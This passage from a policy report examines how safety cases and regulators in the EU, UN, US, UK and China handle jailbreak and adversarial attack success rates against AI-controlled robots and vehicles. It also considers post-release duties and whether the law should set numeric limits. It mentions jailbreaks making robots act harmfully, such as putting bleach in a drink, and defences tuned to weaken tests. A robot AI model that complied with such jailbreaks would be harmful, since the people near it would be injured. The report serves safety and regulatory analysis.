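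The published example of a safety case for misuse safeguards, described earlier, uses an estimate of the effort an attacker needs instead of a single success rate, and the developer keeps updating that estimate after release. This approach would suit robots well because a published jailbreak can suddenly reduce the effort needed.

Suppose a published jailbreak raises the attack success rate on the home humanoid to 50%. The expected injury rate rises to 50 per 100,000 robot-years, and one week at that rate uses up almost all of the year's allowance. If the publicity also makes attacks ten times as common, the allowance lasts less than 18 hours. The safety case therefore has to show how quickly the maker can repair the robots or restrict what they do. A low attack success rate before release would not make up for a repair that takes months, as some of Unitree's did.

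### What robot makers disclose

Robot makers often disclose less about performance than Google does. In August 2026, Utomo compared what five developers had published about how often their robots complete particular tasks. Google gave 11 success rates for Gemini Robotics 2. Physical Intelligence gave rates relative to another system, while Figure showed videos without percentages. Utomo found no success rates from Tesla or Unitree. Companies have good reason to advertise how well their robots do ordinary work. If some disclose so little about that, buyers should not expect them to volunteer attack success rates.

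Some makers limit the risk by restricting where the robot works. Agility Robotics' move from Digits behind barriers to Digit 5 is a release staged by location rather than by number of customers. Restricting the location lowers the chance of injury even if nobody has measured the attack success rate, but it doesn't work in a home, where the robot is meant to be near people.

Robot makers can also have people operate the robots remotely. When 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, the company planned to let employees guide the robot, with the owner's approval, through chores it couldn't yet do by itself. A human operator can refuse an order to put bleach in a drink, even if a jailbreak would have made the robot's planning model comply. But remote control also gives an intruder a way to move the robot without jailbreaking a model, so the maker would have to test the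 security of the operators' accounts and the network connection separately.

### Should the developer set a number in advance?

A single limit would not suit every robot. The acceptable rate in the earlier examples ranged from 0.05% for a frequently attacked humanoid to no limit for a fenced arm, so a universal 1% limit would be far too lenient for the humanoid and would waste money on the arm. A fixed limit would also reward developers for testing with weak attackers, such as the older Google models that never got past Gemini 4 Argon.

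The alternative gives the developer a lot of freedom to judge its own product. The developer chooses the attacks, decides which results to publish and profits from an early release. If a robot does badly in testing, the developer can decide afterwards that restrictions on its use are enough protection. Even an honest developer can misjudge, because people who have worked on a robot for years tend to find the case for releasing it convincing.

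Robot makers also need a model's attack success rate when they are choosing that model, rather than when its successor arrives. Google deserves credit for publishing weak scores, but it presented them as comparisons for newer models. Its July charts set ER 1.6's score for following safety instructions beside ER 2's, and in November ER 2's jailbreak resistance appeared beside Argon's.

A developer can commit to a limit before testing even without a universal one. For each robot and use, it could publish the highest attack success rate it would accept, the kind of attacker, the number of attempts and what counts as a successful attack. An outside group would then run the test, and the developer would publish the result even if it delayed the release. The developer would still choose the limit, but it could no longer change it unnoticed after seeing the result.

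## What do regulators require before and after release?

No regulator appears to have set an acceptable attack success rate for robots or vehicles, and none of the rules described here requires developers to publish their own limit before testing. Regulators rely on broader tests, such as whether a car drives at least as safely as a careful person.

| Rules | Who judges the remaining risk | Test | Do deliberate attacks count? |
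|---|---|---|---|
| EU, machinery | The maker, plus an outside body for some AI safety functions | As little risk as the state of the art allows | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable |
| EU, connected products | Usually the maker | No known exploitable flaws | Yes |
| UN, vehicle cybersecurity | A government approval authority | The risk is "acceptable or tolerable" | Yes |
| UN, automated driving | Usually an approval authority | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Mostly left to the cybersecurity rules |
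| Britain, automated driving | The transport secretary | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Not part of the comparison with drivers |
| US, cars | The maker, until a regulator finds a defect | No unreasonable risk | No separate test |
| US, medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration | Reasonable assurance of safety and security | Yes, by how easily attackers can exploit a flaw |
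| China, humanoids | Undecided | Mandatory standards still to be written | Probably, since one will cover cryptography |

### Robots in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Makers must assess risks and reduce them in the same order as under IEC 61508, from safer design to warnings for users. The regulation doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be. If the state of the art doesn't allow a maker to meet a requirement fully, the maker must come as close as possible. A residual attack success rate of 3% could therefore be lawful for a robot sold in 2027 but unlawful for a new model in 2029, if better defenses are common by then.

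The regulation requires an outside body to check machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and have "self-evolving" behaviour. This might apply to the AI that detects people for a humanoid like Digit 5. It would not apply to a planner that has no safety function, even though attackers often target the planner. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so a maker whose model stops learning before sale could argue that the model needs no outside check.

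Two of the requirements deal with attacks. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption", which covers a tampered update. A jailbreak or a misleading poster leaves the software intact, so it more likely falls under the other requirement, that control systems withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". An owner who jailbreaks their own humanoid would not normally count as a third party, but the maker must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the regulation defines as unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. That seems to include a teenager copying a jailbreak from the internet, but it is less clear whether it includes an expert spending two weeks developing one.

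The regulation also prohibits self-evolving control systems from making a machine act outside its "defined task and movement space". This rule is useful for a welding arm, but the defined task of a home humanoid that does whatever its owner asks could include almost anything. The regulation may not even cover such a robot, because it excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment.

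Makers usually show that a machine complies by following a harmonised standard, one that the EU has recognised for this purpose. According to a guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), five ISO standards relevant to humanoids and legged robots were all still unpublished in September. The new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was awaiting final approval, and ISO 25785-1 had no publication date. Anyone who sells a humanoid in Europe in January may therefore have to show directly that it meets the regulation's general requirements.

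### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a number. Under Article 9, the developer of a high-risk system must judge the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. The developer must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. A developer could satisfy this by choosing a 1% limit on attack success before running an attack test, but the Act doesn't set the limit or require it to concern attacks. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity, and lists tampered training data and inputs designed to fool a model among the attacks to guard against.

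These articles don't yet apply to robots, and may never apply to them directly. In July 2026 the EU published an amendment that postponed the rules for AI built into products until 2 August 2028, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment also moved the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains that makers might otherwise have had to comply with two overlapping sets of rules. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the European Commission must now write the machinery requirements, which must apply from the same date. If the Commission leaves out the duty to define thresholds in advance, robot makers won't be bound by the part of the AI Act most relevant to attack success rates.

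The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device, but not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 and include a ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act ties this ban to the maker's risk assessment, so regulators will more likely expect makers to fix the serious weaknesses they find than to eliminate every known one. Read literally, the ban would be stricter than any percentage limit, and no robot with a language model could meet it for long. If 30 of 1,000 jailbreaks succeed in a maker's own test, for example, the maker knows 30 ways to exploit the robot.

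### Cars under attack

Car makers can't judge the risk of attacks alone. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, a government approval authority has to approve each type of vehicle before sale:

1. The maker carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and decides, against its risk criteria, whether each risk is acceptable or tolerable.
2. It adds protection in proportion to the risks and tests whether the protection works.
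3. The authority checks the documents and has a vehicle tested, with a focus on the high risks.
4. If the maker has overlooked a listed threat or tested too little, the authority must refuse approval.

The listed threats include stolen cryptographic keys, tampered updates and interference with sensors. Jailbreaks and images that mislead a camera are not on the list, but the maker also has to consider "any other relevant risk".

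Before an authority grants its first approval, it must tell the other authorities what minimum performance levels it has adopted. In principle, one of those levels could be an attack success rate. The authorities exchange this information through a secure database, so a numerical limit could exist without the public knowing.

### Comparison with a careful driver

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted separate rules for automated driving itself, and the version for countries that recognise each other's approvals is Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An official involved expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote. An automated car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver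 and pose no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the maker shows this with a safety case, because the drafters chose not to set a single performance figure.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The transport secretary authorises vehicles and can later suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

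EU rules for driverless vehicles suggest a limit on deaths rather than on successful attacks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defined an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The maker sets the acceptance criteria, and a footnote in the 2022 text suggests 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation as a guide. One can derive a limit on successful attacks from that figure by estimating the other inputs. For example, if a robotaxi runs 5,000 hours a year and the maker reserves a tenth of the allowance for attacks, attacks may cause at most 0.00005 deaths per car each year. If each car is attacked once a year and 1% of successful attacks kill somebody, at most 0.5% of attacks may succeed.

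Comparing a car with a human driver can also help judge a single attack. If a printed pattern that any driver would ignore makes the car swerve, the car has driven worse than a careful person would have. But attacks are rare, so such an event will barely change an average over millions of ordinary miles.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

American car makers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the federal regulator can order a recall if it later finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Household robots need no general federal safety approval before sale. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and California requires companies to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles.

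In the best-known comparison with human drivers, robotaxi operator Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Fortune reported in November 2026. The analysis is Waymo's own, but the difference is far too large to be chance over that distance.

The figure describes ordinary driving and provides almost no information about attacks. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, or 820 fewer. An attack on all 3,871 robotaxis that Waymo recalled in June would cancel that benefit if about one car in five crashed and injured somebody. No such attack has happened, and comparing past crashes can't show how likely one is.

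California also acted on a specific weakness despite a good average. From 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another appeared to try to bypass a police traffic break (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo emphasised that the construction incident involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

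The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and the June recall was meant to keep the cars out of construction zones, but the problem recurred. Waymo must now show that its corrective action works before the DMV lifts the ban. Meanwhile, it has also paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

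The DMV was right not to rely on the average, because the cars' good performance elsewhere doesn't make construction workers on foot any safer. A regulator could treat attacks the same way. If a robot resists 97% of attacks but the other 3% all use one trick, the regulator could forbid the use in which that trick is dangerous until the maker fixes the vulnerability. The DMV's ban affected only part of Waymo's business, which makes such an order easier to issue than a complete shutdown.

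### Medical devices and exploitability

Nobody knows how often attacks will come, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with this problem most directly. Its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* advises makers to assess exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a flaw, together with the harm to patients, instead of estimating the probability of an attack from past data. A surgical robot with an easily exploited flaw in its arm control would therefore need a fix even if nobody has ever attacked such a robot.

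In the earlier example, the residual attack success rate was 3%, and all 30 successes in 1,000 attempts came from three scenarios. A reviewer who follows the FDA's approach would ask what went wrong in each scenario, whether an attacker could repeat it, and what it could do to a patient, rather than whether 3% is low enough. If a beginner could repeat one of the attacks every time, the low average would not justify accepting the risk.

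The approach suits ordinary software better than language models. A programmer can usually find and fix the line of code behind a flaw, but rewording a harmful request to sound harmless works for many requests and has no single cause to fix. Ignoring how often attacks happen can also waste money on protecting robots that nobody attacks. Still, exploitability is easier to test than attack frequency, and testers can measure it before release.

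### China's planned standards

China's market regulator approved six national standards specifically for humanoid robots in 2026, including one on how the robots perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The perception standard has a GB/T code, which means it is a recommendation.

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists their subjects, which include mechanical safety, cryptography, data recording and ethics. Under the ethics standard, each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever is responsible. The consultation, from 3 to 9 December, concerns plans for the standards, so it is too early to know who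 will judge the remaining risk or whether makers will have to report attack tests.

The cryptography standard could do the most to limit fleet-wide attacks if it requires each robot to have its own keys. Unitree, whose robots used the same keys, is helping to draft the ethics standard. The company brings practical experience, but it can also influence rules for its own products.

China may deploy humanoid robots at scale before it finishes the standards for them. A ministry draft from August calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, while a separate programme aims for the capacity to deploy about 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026 (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)).

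### Duties after release

A newly published jailbreak can make a robot far easier to attack even if the robot itself hasn't changed, so an approval based on last year's attack test may be worthless. The rules that apply after release therefore matter at least as much as those that apply before it.

| Rules | What the maker has to do, and when |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and send details within 72 hours |
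| FDA guidance for devices in use | Tell customers within 30 days and fix the flaw within 60, to avoid a formal report when nobody has been seriously hurt |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Deal with threats within a "reasonable timeframe" and report on new attacks at least once a year |
| Machinery Regulation | Correct, withdraw or recall the product immediately on learning that it breaks the rules |

The speed of a maker's response affects how many injuries occur. In the earlier example, a jailbreak raises the attack success rate on the home humanoid to 50%, and a fleet of 10,000 would then cause about five serious injuries a year. The maker can expect all five if it takes a year to respond, but fewer than one if it takes 60 days.

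Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report flaws that a malicious person has exploited without the owner's permission. If thousands of owners jailbreak their own humanoids, the maker may have nothing to report, even though the robots could hurt visitors. A regulator that wants to know about such jailbreaks would have to ask makers to report them.

Regulation No. 155 is slower but could produce better data. It requires car makers to be able to analyse attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and most risk calculations lack a figure for how often attacks are attempted. For automated cars, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit reportable. A similar duty for robots would let makers estimate the frequency of attacks from data instead of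 guessing.

EU law distinguishes between a withdrawal, which stops products in the supply chain from reaching customers, and a recall, which brings back products that customers already have. A withdrawal doesn't help people who already live with the robot, and a recall helps them only if owners respond. Someone who relies on a humanoid to get out of bed may not send it back. A software update is quicker for many flaws, but it can't replace a motor that is too strong.

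A maker can also argue that its robot met the legal requirements when it was sold and that nobody could have foreseen the new attack. National authorities in the EU can still act against a compliant product that turns out to be dangerous, but they first have to notice the danger and justify acting. California didn't face this problem with Waymo, because the state can restrict a permit after granting it. The permit also works well because Waymo operates the cars and can take them off the freeway itself. The maker of a privately owned humanoid may not be able to restrict its use in this way.

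Regulators could make a robot's approval expire unless the maker repeats its attack tests with current methods, much as a car maker's cybersecurity certificate under Regulation No. 155 expires after at most three years. Three years is far too long for AI models. Testing every few months, and after each change of planner, would come closer to matching the speed at which attacks improve.

### Should the law set a number?

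The best argument for a legal limit is that makers now largely judge their own robots. Under a standard of "as low as the state of the art allows", a company can decide that its 5% attack success rate is the state of the art. If the law set a limit of 1% and prescribed a test, an inspector could check the result. A limit would also protect careful makers from competitors who save money on security.

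Critics can object that the percentage means little without the test behind it. Regulators could answer this by specifying an official test in detail, but developers will tune their guards to it. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had scored nearly perfectly on tests of that kind. Regulators could reduce the tuning by hiring outside attackers whose methods stay secret until the test is over.

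Regulators could set different limits for different classes of robot, as they do for many other products, which weakens the objection that one number can't suit every robot. Slow lawmaking is a harder problem. The UN rules on automated driving took about ten years, and the EU has already postponed its AI rules for products. A limit written into a statute would probably be out of date before the first inspection, so it would have to go into a technical document that regulators can revise quickly.

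Makers may also treat a limit as a target. A maker whose robot already meets the limit, with an attack success rate of 0.9%, has no legal reason to add a cheap safeguard that would lower the rate to 0.2%. A law on attacks could avoid this by also requiring makers to take every reasonable precaution, as Britain requires of employers for workplace risks.

On balance, a legal limit on deaths or serious injuries makes more sense than one on the attack success rate, because it stays valid when attacks and defences change. The EU's guide figure for driverless vehicles shows that regulators are willing to put such numbers in writing. A maker would then have to show that its attack success rate, for a stated attacker and frequency of attacks, keeps the robot within the limit. The limit would be hard to enforce because deaths are too rare for an inspector to check it directly on a new robot. In practice,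 the regulator would still be arguing with the maker about the attack test.
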